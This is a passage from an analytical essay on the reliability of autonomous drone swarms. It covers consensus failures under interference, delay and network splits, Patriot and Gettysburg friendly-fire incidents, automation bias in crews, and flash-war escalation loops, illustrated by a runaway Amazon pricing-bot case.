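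In principle, the remedy is for each drone to transmit its own reading as well as its verdict, which takes only one extra bit if the reading is yes-or-no. Later drones can then count the readings, and the swarm is back to an ordinary vote. Even if drones only follow their own sensors when the evidence is tied, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 0.3%, because it then takes two early misreadings to start one.

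Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, studied another remedy, in which some members ignore everyone else and report only what they observe. They proved that this eventually breaks wrong cascades, even if the others do not know which members are doing it. But the proof concerns long sequences of decisions, and a swarm of ten may have attacked by the tenth decision, before the cascade breaks.

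The order of reports matters too. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first member to report is slightly better informed than the rest, every later member copies it, and the group is only as accurate as that one member. A swarm that lets the member with the best camera report first would have this weakness. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, guarded against it by having judges vote from most junior to most senior.

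Averaging has a similar flaw. If one drone in ten starts with an estimate that is 100 metres out, the agreed position shifts by only 10 metres. But if a fault also stops that drone from updating its estimate, the others' estimates gradually shift the full 100 metres to match it, because they keep averaging in a value that never changes. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes a similar problem with movement, in which each robot averages its neighbours' motion and a faulty one leads the others astray.

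In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) measured how much interference a swarm can tolerate. They ran simulations and 24 trials with 50 small real robots, which had to agree on the better of two options. Under the simplest rule, each robot copied a random neighbour's opinion. When the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, the swarm reached a stable majority only if no more than about 5% of updates came from interference, such as a stubborn robot or an altered message, rather than a neighbour's honest opinion. With more interference, the swarm usually stayed split.

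A second rule, modelled on honeybees choosing a nest site, did much better. A robot that received a conflicting opinion became undecided, and only undecided robots adopted a neighbour's opinion. These swarms kept a clear majority until interference reached roughly 17% or 40% of updates, depending on how the robots handled it. But the majority sometimes favoured the worse option.

The honeybee rule is better for most uses. A rescue swarm, for example, is useless if it cannot reach a decision. The ranking may reverse for a decision to attack, because a swarm that quickly agrees on the wrong answer is more dangerous than one that deadlocks and holds its fire.

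### Delay

Accurate information can also cause trouble if it arrives late. In the standard averaging rule with a message delay of τ, drone *i* changes its estimate *x*ᵢ at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ [*x*ⱼ(*t* − τ) − *x*ᵢ(*t* − τ)],

where the sum runs over its neighbours *j* and the weight *a*ᵢⱼ sets how strongly each one pulls. The drone is correcting a disagreement that existed τ seconds ago. If the correction is strong and the delay long, it overshoots, the others overshoot in the opposite direction, and the swings grow.

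In *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), Olfati-Saber and Murray gave the exact condition for a network with two-way links and the same delay on each. The drones settle on the average of their starting estimates if and only if

τ < π ÷ 2λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a table of the links: each drone's total link weight stands on the diagonal, and minus the weight of each link stands elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is the rate at which the network corrects the kind of disagreement that it corrects fastest.

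If all *n* drones are linked to each other and every weight is 1 per second, the largest eigenvalue is *n*. Ten drones can therefore tolerate a delay of up to π/20, or 0.157 seconds, but 100 drones can tolerate only π/200, or 0.016 seconds. A delay of 0.05 seconds would be harmless with ten drones, but with 100 it would make their estimates of a target's position swing further and further apart, even if every sensor had been right at the start.

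Dividing each weight by the drone's number of neighbours removes this problem. Each drone then moves towards its neighbours' average instead of adding up 99 separate corrections. The largest eigenvalue becomes *n* ÷ (*n* − 1), which stays close to 1 however large the swarm is.

| Drones, all linked to each other | Delay limit, unit weights | Delay limit, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.157 s | 1.41 s |
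| 100 | 0.016 s | 1.56 s |

Rescaling the weights slows agreement. If there were no delay, 100 drones with unit weights would remove most of their disagreement in a hundredth of a second, while with rescaled weights they need about a second. A designer who wants fast agreement will be tempted to raise the weights again.

Fewer links do not necessarily help. If 99 drones communicate only through one relay drone, the largest eigenvalue is still 100 with unit weights, so the limit is the same as when every drone is linked to every other. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against such hubs for this reason. They also describe a formation that became unstable when one vehicle started using its position relative to one more vehicle.

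These limits are illustrations more than predictions. The condition assumes that a drone uses outdated values of both its own estimate and its neighbours' estimates. *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015) finds this assumption in almost all work on delayed consensus. If the software instead compares old messages with the drone's current estimate, a different condition applies, and the group generally does not settle on the exact average.

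### A split network

Drones that spread out to search sometimes lose contact with each other. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats these dropouts as normal in real flights. Jamming makes them worse, and *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that one broken link can lead to a loss of communication across the whole network.

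When a swarm splits, each part usually keeps operating. In the search-and-rescue design with auctions, every cut-off subgroup elects its own leader, which is sensible when the task is to find survivors. But *CC-OPI* (2026), which proposes a new way to assign tasks, criticises existing methods for treating an isolated group's view as the whole truth. Averaging has the same weakness, because the drones in each half agree with each other and their estimates don't show that the other half has settled on a different number.

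Suppose a ridge separates ten armed drones into two groups of five. One group detects a red cross on a vehicle and removes the vehicle from the target list, but the other group does not receive the message and attacks the vehicle. The groups may also send drones against the same target, or each may carry out three attacks when the commander meant three to be the limit for the whole swarm.

If a group may attack when a majority of the drones in contact agree, three wrong drones out of five can trigger an attack. With independent errors of 5%, that happens about 0.12% of the time in each group, roughly 400 times as often as six wrong out of ten. If the rule still requires six votes, neither group can attack. However, a swarm that has lost five drones to enemy fire cannot attack either, and its software may be unable to tell a destroyed drone from a silent one, so a military that expects losses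 will find the stricter rule hard to accept.

Reconnecting does not immediately solve the problem. According to *CC-OPI*, existing methods settle conflicts between merging groups by comparing current bids and ignore the distance drones have already flown. Tasks then pass back and forth between drones, and a drone that loses one task may not reach another in time. The corrected target list also comes too late if a drone has already struck the vehicle with the red cross.

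Swarms can split without any radio failure. Shefi and colleagues simulated 40 robots, eight of them stuck, and had each robot pause from time to time to see which neighbours were moving. Two healthy robots that paused together could each classify the other as broken. When robots avoided every neighbour they had classified as broken, the swarm split into groups that headed in different directions. Having robots treat a suspect as broken only half the time, at random, fixed the problem.

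### When redundancy makes a swarm safer

There are good reasons to expect swarms to be more reliable than single weapons. When the drones' errors are independent, requiring six of ten to vote for an attack nearly eliminates false attacks, and if each drone also misses 5% of real targets, the vote reduces misses to about 6 in 100,000. A single drone with the same sensor can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A swarm can also keep operating after losing some of its drones.

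Experiments give the strongest evidence that a swarm can tolerate a faulty member when that member simply drops out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to work as a team. Its simulated missions began with five drones, any of which could fail at any step. Training with teams of different sizes was enough for the survivors to keep performing well, and adding failures to the training did not consistently improve performance further.

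Faulty robots that stay in the group do little harm if the others can go around them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots in which 20% to 60% had sensor or motor faults. In open space, motor failures had little or no effect on the healthy robots. In confined spaces, or where robots had to stay linked in a chain, one failure could strand others. Robots are similarly vulnerable when they depend on a leader. In *SubCDM* (2025), malfunctions in a group without leaders reduced the number of robots taking part in a decision by 11%, close to the share that were faulty. The version with leaders was less robust.

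A larger swarm is no safer if its members keep responding to a broken one as if it were healthy. When Shefi and colleagues simulated swarms without the pausing method, robots clustered around stuck neighbours. With 10% or 20% of the robots stuck, the rest lined up more slowly or not at all. The same percentage of faults seemed to affect larger swarms more.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, studied swarm members that actively misbehave. In several simulated games, a faulty agent acted either at random or as harmfully as possible. During training, a second program learned which agent to disrupt and when. Compared with ordinary training, training against these faults raised the final score by 115% in a StarCraft battle with three units per side and by 9% with eight. These percentages measure the benefit of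 the training, not the damage from the faults, and each is an average of only three training runs, but the difference fits the idea that one bad member matters more in a small team. In a traffic game, the second program caused faults mostly at intersections, entrances and exits, where the agents had the least room to work around them.

Redundancy makes a swarm's decision to attack more reliable if the drones' errors are mostly independent, if the drones exchange sensor readings as well as conclusions, and if a fixed share of the original swarm must agree. Software can enforce the last two conditions. Independence is harder to achieve because identical drones have the same blind spots. Giving some of them a different kind of sensor would help, since paint that fools a daylight camera may not fool a thermal one. How much it helps depends on how often both sensors are wrong about the same object,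 which a military would have to measure in trials.

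## How friendly systems come to shoot at each other

Drones in one swarm can recognise each other because they share software and data links. An air-defence battery and a passing jet share much less, especially if they belong to different services or countries. The battery's crew and software have to identify the jet from a distance, often within seconds and sometimes at night.

The most direct way to identify a friendly aircraft is IFF, a coded radio query and reply. The battery sends a signal, the aircraft's transponder replies with a code, and the battery's equipment checks the reply against its stored codes. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is ambiguous, because the aircraft could be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

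Other information can help identify a silent aircraft. Radars on land, ships and aircraft record each object's position and movement as a track. Units that exchange tracks over data links have a shared air picture, so a battery can learn that another radar has followed the silent aircraft since take-off. Commanders can also reserve corridors for returning aircraft. Friendly fire becomes much more likely when several of these protections fail together, as they did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

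### Three incidents in Iraq

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, its task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

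The first aircraft was a British Tornado. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) sets out the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry's findings and reanalyses the case with a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

1. The Tornado's encrypted IFF passed a check on the ground before the mission.
2. The IFF later failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit did not always display such a failure, so the navigator, who had checked the switches, had no reason to suspect one.
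3. The Tornado returned to Kuwait and began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, at the speed and height that the procedures required.
4. The Patriot software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, and not just those that Iraq was known to have.
5. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. It could try only the encrypted code, because nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used.
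6. The crew had no second source to consult. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the full air picture.
7. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed, and the missile killed both airmen.

The accident happened at 2:48 in the morning in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The inquiry found no fault with the soldiers.

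Without an IFF reply, the crew had no proof that the aircraft was friendly. The missing reply also made the software more likely to classify the aircraft as a missile, because it was one of the criteria. Two checks that looked separate therefore failed for the same reason. The loss was not strictly an emergent failure, since the transponder had broken. But a broken transponder is dangerous only when the aircraft meets a battery that treats a missing reply as suspicious, and most of the other equipment worked roughly as its designers had intended.

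Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The RAF inquiry put it at about a minute and found that the software might have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the flight time of the supposed missile and the shorter period in which the crew could still intercept it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery when it was hit, or one minute's flying time. Covering that distance in a minute would require 960 miles per hour, well above the speed of sound, so a jet coming in to land was probably more than a minute away. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed soldiers.

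The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, but according to its public summary, the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes.

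In the third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Together with the loss of the Tornado, this suggests how two friendly weapons could end up firing at each other, although no such exchange happened in 2003. Aircraft use anti-radiation missiles against radars, and the batteries had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence. If a pilot attacked a friendly radar, the battery might fire back, and its software might misclassify the aircraft as another missile.

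The Defense Science Board traced the incidents to three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF worked very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The shared air picture hardly existed, because Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably exchange tracks or tell when two tracks came from the same object, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot ran in a largely automatic mode that suited heavy missile attacks, although nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board wanted operators to have more control.

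### Why the crews trusted the software

Giving operators more control only helps if they use it. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre worried that Patriot crews had an "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain it. Hawley, who worked on the project, traced the problem through 25 years of Patriot's development.

Patriot's crews originally controlled the system by hand. Engineers added automation piece by piece, until the crews were mainly supervising software. Designers paid little attention to which tasks remained for the crews, whether crews could do them, or how to train crews for them. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures didn't account for this. The Army assumed that crews would catch these errors and never tested whether they could.

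Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made matters worse by encouraging a culture that Hawley sums up as reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

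Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he puts less weight on the operators' psychology than on decisions others made years earlier. The crews mostly did what the Army had taught them. They were supposed to correct the software's mistakes, but nobody had told them which mistakes to expect.

The Army later revised Patriot's software and tried out a larger command post to give crews a better picture. In a 2006 test, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team found that the soldiers in the test had not been properly trained, so the new software may have been an improvement. The result suggests that adding people and screens achieves little if the people have not practised with confusing situations.

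### Why friendly traffic makes small errors costly

How safe Patriot looks depends on whether the two shootdowns are compared with sorties or with engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries shot down roughly 1 in 20,500. But American batteries carried out only 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were fratricides.

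The figures differ because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The share of engagements that are against friends is

*Fe* ÷ (*Fe* + *Mh*),

where *F* is the number of friendly flights, *e* is the chance that a battery attacks any one of them, *M* is the number of enemy missiles and *h* is the chance of engaging each one. In 2003, *Fe* was 41,000 × 1/20,500, or 2, and *Mh* was 9 × 1, or 9. The share was therefore 2 ÷ 11.

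If Iraq had fired more missiles, the same error rate would have looked much better. The table holds the number of fratricides at two and changes only the number of missiles.

| Enemy missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft attacked | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 9, as in 2003 | 2 | 18% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

This is why a mode designed for mass missile attacks can be a poor choice when attacks are rare. With fewer real targets, a larger share of the software's alarms are false, even though it makes no more mistakes than before. To bring the share of fratricides in 2003 down to 1%, the Army would have had to cut the error rate to about 1 in 450,000 flights, about 22 times lower than it was.

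The rate of 1 in 20,500 is a rough estimate. It rests on two incidents, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000. Many flights also never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation far lower.

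Independent checks are the most powerful way to reduce the rate. Suppose that 1 in 100 friendly flights resembles a missile for a moment, that 1 in 100 fails to answer the IFF query, and that crews approve half of the resulting alarms. If these events are independent, the chance of an attack is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000 per flight,

or about two attacks in 41,000 flights. A further check that fails independently once in 100 times would lower this to 1 in 2 million, which makes even one fratricide in the whole campaign unlikely.

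But the further check has to be independent of the first. A second IFF code may not be, because a power failure can disable both codes at once. Loading the simpler code might therefore not have saved the Tornado, even though the RAF inquiry counted the missing code as a factor. A track from another radar would have been a better safeguard, since it does not rely on the aircraft's transponder.

### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

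Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. According to Air Force Times, the Navy's investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable.

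Identification had been unreliable for weeks. The IFF system had repeated faults that the carrier's group of ships left largely unaddressed, and Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, often dropped out. That evening Link 16 was down for about three hours and came back more than two hours before the shooting, but the investigators blamed a "false belief" that it and IFF were working properly. Such a belief may be more dangerous than a complete failure, because a crew that knows its equipment has failed can take extra care.

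People were also wrong about which aircraft were still flying. The plan for that night's air defence had not been fully approved, and some units never received it. The carrier's jets had been attacking the Houthis, a Yemeni force. When the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, commanders sent more jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain. Some later radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Two of the jets appeared in the system as "unknown", and the crew mistook a returning aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile.

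Warnings came quickly. A legal officer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, far longer than the 16 seconds in the favourable time budget for halting a swarm.

In a summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy also blames a lack of joint training, weak cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The two ships had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The incident poses a problem for high-reliability theory, because the flight-deck habit of stopping when anyone sees a danger evidently did not extend to a nearby cruiser's decision to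 fire.

The *Gettysburg* case also shows that one mistake can lead to several attacks. The cruiser's crew misunderstood which aircraft were in the air, and that single misunderstanding put all three jets at risk. An autonomous weapon relying on the same faulty data would have the same problem, and it could attack successive targets faster.

### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March 2026, three days into the war between the United States and Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in the first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and noted that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

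Another aircraft, rather than a missile battery on the ground, probably shot down the three U.S. F-15Es. Sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single pilot may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed this.

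A former American fighter pilot found the incident hard to explain. A pilot should query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, get close enough to identify it by eye. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, but the former pilot said a silent transponder would not justify an attack unless the aircraft also showed hostile intent.

The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and TWZ notes that the threat from Iranian aircraft was real. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that three Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their raid had caused the confusion. This is weak evidence, because the pilots had a motive to exaggerate and their faces were hidden. If they were right, an enemy provoked friendly fire just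 by putting a few aircraft in the right place.

Another American fighter, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, after several Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Two days later, the military gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

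CENTCOM has not named the type of aircraft responsible or explained how the mistake happened. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it was not clear whether a weapon had hit the F-16 directly. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an unnamed official confirmed American forces had fired on it. A full investigation is under way.

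The Pentagon's chief spokesman said that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term draws attention to the final choice of target, but in the best-documented cases, most of what went wrong happened earlier, when equipment failed to identify an aircraft or nobody passed on what another unit knew.

### Friendly drones

Small drones are even harder to identify than jets. A transponder adds cost and weight, and its replies could reveal the drone's position. The enemy could also search the wreckage for codes, much as Ukrainian investigators read the software of the Zaporizhzhia drone. Without transponders, units have to agree on routes and times or warn each other by radio, which is difficult when many units launch drones at short notice.

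Interceptor drones in Ukraine may well have hit friendly drones, but there seems to be no published investigation as detailed as those into the Tornado and the *Gettysburg*. Such losses would be easy to overlook because a pilot whose video suddenly cuts out may not know whether an enemy jammer, a fault or a friendly interceptor caused it.

Militaries may also tolerate more mistakes when no pilot is at risk. If 500 friendly and 50 hostile drones cross an area in a day, and autonomous interceptors attack every hostile drone and 2% of the friendly ones, then ten of their 60 targets are friendly. A commander might accept that if the drones are cheap. The same error rate would be disastrous for crewed aircraft, since 41,000 friendly flights would lead to 820 attacks on them. Interceptors that are acceptable among drones could therefore be far too dangerous near an air base.

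### Would more automation have helped?

| Target | Mistaken for | Who fired | Known problems with identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Patriot crew | IFF fault, missing code, no data link |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Patriot battery, in a largely automatic mode | Software misclassification |
| Patriot battery, 2003 | Enemy missile system | US aircraft | Not public |
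| Super Hornet, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | Cruiser's crew | Faulty IFF, unreliable data link, false belief that the jets had landed |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Probably a Kuwaiti pilot | Not public |
| F-16, 2026 | Not public | Another US aircraft | Under investigation |

These cases are evidence that identification can fail in a tightly coupled way, with one fault leading to an attack before anybody finds a second source of information. In most of them, people fired or approved the shot, so they are not examples of autonomous weapons acting alone. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses the Patriot fratricides alongside the shootdowns of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, which suggests that the problem also affects civilian aircraft. Autonomous weapons would have the same problem if they depended on the same transponders, data links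 and classification rules.

Better software might have prevented some of these mistakes, since a program would not forget that two jets were still in the air or skip an IFF query under stress. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* expects AI tools to get better at telling threats apart, which would let soldiers decide faster. The Army is also connecting Patriot and other missile-defence systems to a common command network, so a battery should less often have to operate alone.

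This argument is reasonable for the *Gettysburg*, where people failed to combine information that was partly available. But the software would also have needed accurate data, and the data link and IFF were among the things that went wrong. The argument is weaker for the two aircraft that Patriot shot down, because the software made the first mistake both times. Hawley also notes that Patriot's developers had already been looking to artificial intelligence to fix misclassification while the problem persisted.

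The opposing claim is that full automation would have fired sooner and more often. The Tornado case supports the claim that it would have fired sooner. According to the RAF inquiry, waiting might have let the software correct itself, so removing the crew's delay would have removed one of the few remaining chances to save the aircraft.

Whether automation would have fired more often depends on how many false alarms the crews rejected, but the public record covers the aircraft they shot down and not the ones they spared. If Patriot crews rejected half of the false alarms in 2003, full automation would have doubled the number of aircraft shot down from two to four. If they approved every alarm, as Hawley's account of their training might suggest, the number would have stayed at two.

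Both claims can be partly right, because identifying a target and firing at it are separate tasks. Software could combine tracks from many radars and warn the crew when the tracks conflict, while a person still decides whether to fire. Waiting for that decision is usually less risky with aircraft than with ballistic missiles, which arrive faster. But a person with ten seconds and only the software's classification to go on can do little except trust it or refuse to fire.

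Some of the best safeguards therefore work before the aircraft and the battery meet. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF just after take-off and changing the cockpit warning to show every type of IFF failure. With either measure, the crew could have learned of the fault in time to follow the procedures for returning without IFF. The inquiry found those procedures misleading, so the RAF would have had to correct them as well.

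## How opposing weapons can drive each other to escalate

Friendly units that fire on each other usually stop once somebody recognises the mistake. Opponents have less reason to stop, because even an accidental shot looks like an attack that calls for a response. If weapons on both sides returned fire automatically, they could start a flash war, in which fighting escalates faster than people can intervene.

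Scharre warned in 2016 that opposing autonomous weapons could drive each other to escalate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) gave this danger as one of their main reasons for wanting a ban on autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* reports that Horowitz, an American political scientist, attributes the danger to higher speed and reduced human control. He has also set out the case against this concern.

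### The argument step by step

Taken together, these accounts rest on six premises.

1. Both sides have autonomous weapons within reach of each other. Altmann and Sauer exclude conflicts in which only one side has them.
2. Each side keeps its software's rules secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sets of weapons will behave together.
3. The side that reacts first gains an advantage, so both sides shorten human approval or remove it.
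4. Sensors sometimes indicate an attack that is not happening. Altmann and Sauer's examples are sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side and a simple malfunction.
5. The weapons respond by evading or firing, and the other side's weapons treat that response as a new sign of attack.
6. No authority above the two sides can order both to stop.

If all six premises hold, one false alarm could set off a long chain of attacks. But the premises do not show that the chain would grow, since two patrols can react to each other by firing one shot each and then stop. Growth depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes, and none of these papers measures that.

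### Why each side wants to react first

A remotely controlled drone has to wait for its operator's commands. Altmann and Sauer point out that a drone without this delay has a clear advantage over a slower opponent. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events outpace human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate such decisions to machines would force the country to decide how to compete. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes this competition as an arms race in speed. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how anyone would impose it.

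Faster fighting also makes it more dangerous to respond slowly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's view that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. A commander who fears a quick defeat has more reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

A simple calculation shows how a rule that looks sensible can lead to hasty fire. Suppose software must decide whether to fire when an alarm may be false. If the alarm is real, waiting costs *L* boats. If it is false, firing starts a needless fight that costs *C* boats. Firing has the lower expected cost when the chance of a real attack is above

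*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If waiting during a real attack would lose ten boats and a needless fight would lose two, the software should fire whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 17%. But a needless fight could also start a war. If the designers count that risk as equivalent to losing 1,000 boats, the threshold rises to 99%. Software that learns in exercises to save boats will tend towards the lower threshold unless somebody includes the risk of war in its instructions.

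The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* makes a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had attacked. The game fits software that aims only to win the current battle better than it fits two governments that want peace, because each government would prefer to wait if it were sure the other would too. Such governments attack because they doubt that the other will wait, and better information can reduce that doubt.

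### A simple model of the exchange

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose each northern engagement provokes *s* southern engagements on average, and each southern engagement provokes *n* northern ones. After both sides have responded, one northern engagement has led to *n* × *s* more northern ones on average. This product is the loop gain, *R*. For example, if *s* is 1.5 and *n* is 0.6, *R* is 0.9.

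Starting from one northern engagement, the expected northern total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

When *R* is below 1, this adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − *R*), which is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9. The southern total is *s* times as large. When *R* is 1.1, each cycle brings 10% more engagements than the one before, and the exchange grows until weapons or targets run out.

Suppose each side takes one second to respond, so a full cycle lasts two seconds. The table compares an operator who stops the exchange after 16 seconds with one who takes a minute. The 16 seconds is the favourable time budget for halting a swarm.

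| Loop gain | Northern engagements after 16 seconds (8 cycles) | After 60 seconds (30 cycles) | If nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 13.6 | 182 | Grows until weapons or targets run out |

With a gain of 0.5, the operator's speed makes no practical difference because the exchange ends almost at once. With a gain of 1.1, an operator who takes a minute allows about 13 times as many engagements as one who takes 16 seconds. A northern patrol of 20 boats with eight missiles each would run out after about 58 seconds, just before the slower operator intervened.

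The gain matters even more. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the total after a minute about 19-fold, yet an engineer who can read only one of the two sets of rules might see almost no difference between them.

Each cycle takes longer when humans set the pace. If officers on both sides took two minutes for each response, 30 cycles would last two hours. A gain of 1.1 would still produce growth with each cycle, but people would have time to notice the pattern and change their orders.

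The gain is also only an average, so an exchange can die out by itself even when the gain is above 1. If the number of further engagements each engagement triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events, about 82% of exchanges with a gain of 1.1 die out. A military could therefore see ten incidents in a row end harmlessly, which would happen about 14% of the time, and wrongly conclude that its weapons were safe.

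In a real exchange, the gain would change over time. Sunk boats cannot return fire, so losses lower the gain, while a general alert could raise it by making the remaining boats quicker to shoot.

### Two booksellers and a $23 million textbook

In April 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon got into a loop with a gain above 1. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen (2011) describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the pattern.

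1. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook.
2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, an increase of nearly 27%. Eisen recorded one of bordeebook's early prices as $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at this rate would have raised it to about $23.7 million, and the exact calculated price is within $50 of the actual peak on 18 April.

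Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if a customer ordered it. Neither program had a limit to prevent absurd prices.

The case also shows that a mild rule on one side may not stop escalation. Each day, the first seller undercut its rival by only 0.17%, while the second priced its copy 27% above the first's. The first seller would have had to undercut by more than 21% to stop the climb on its own.

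On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The rival's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's, so its rule was still running. A week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that profnath had dropped out of the contest.

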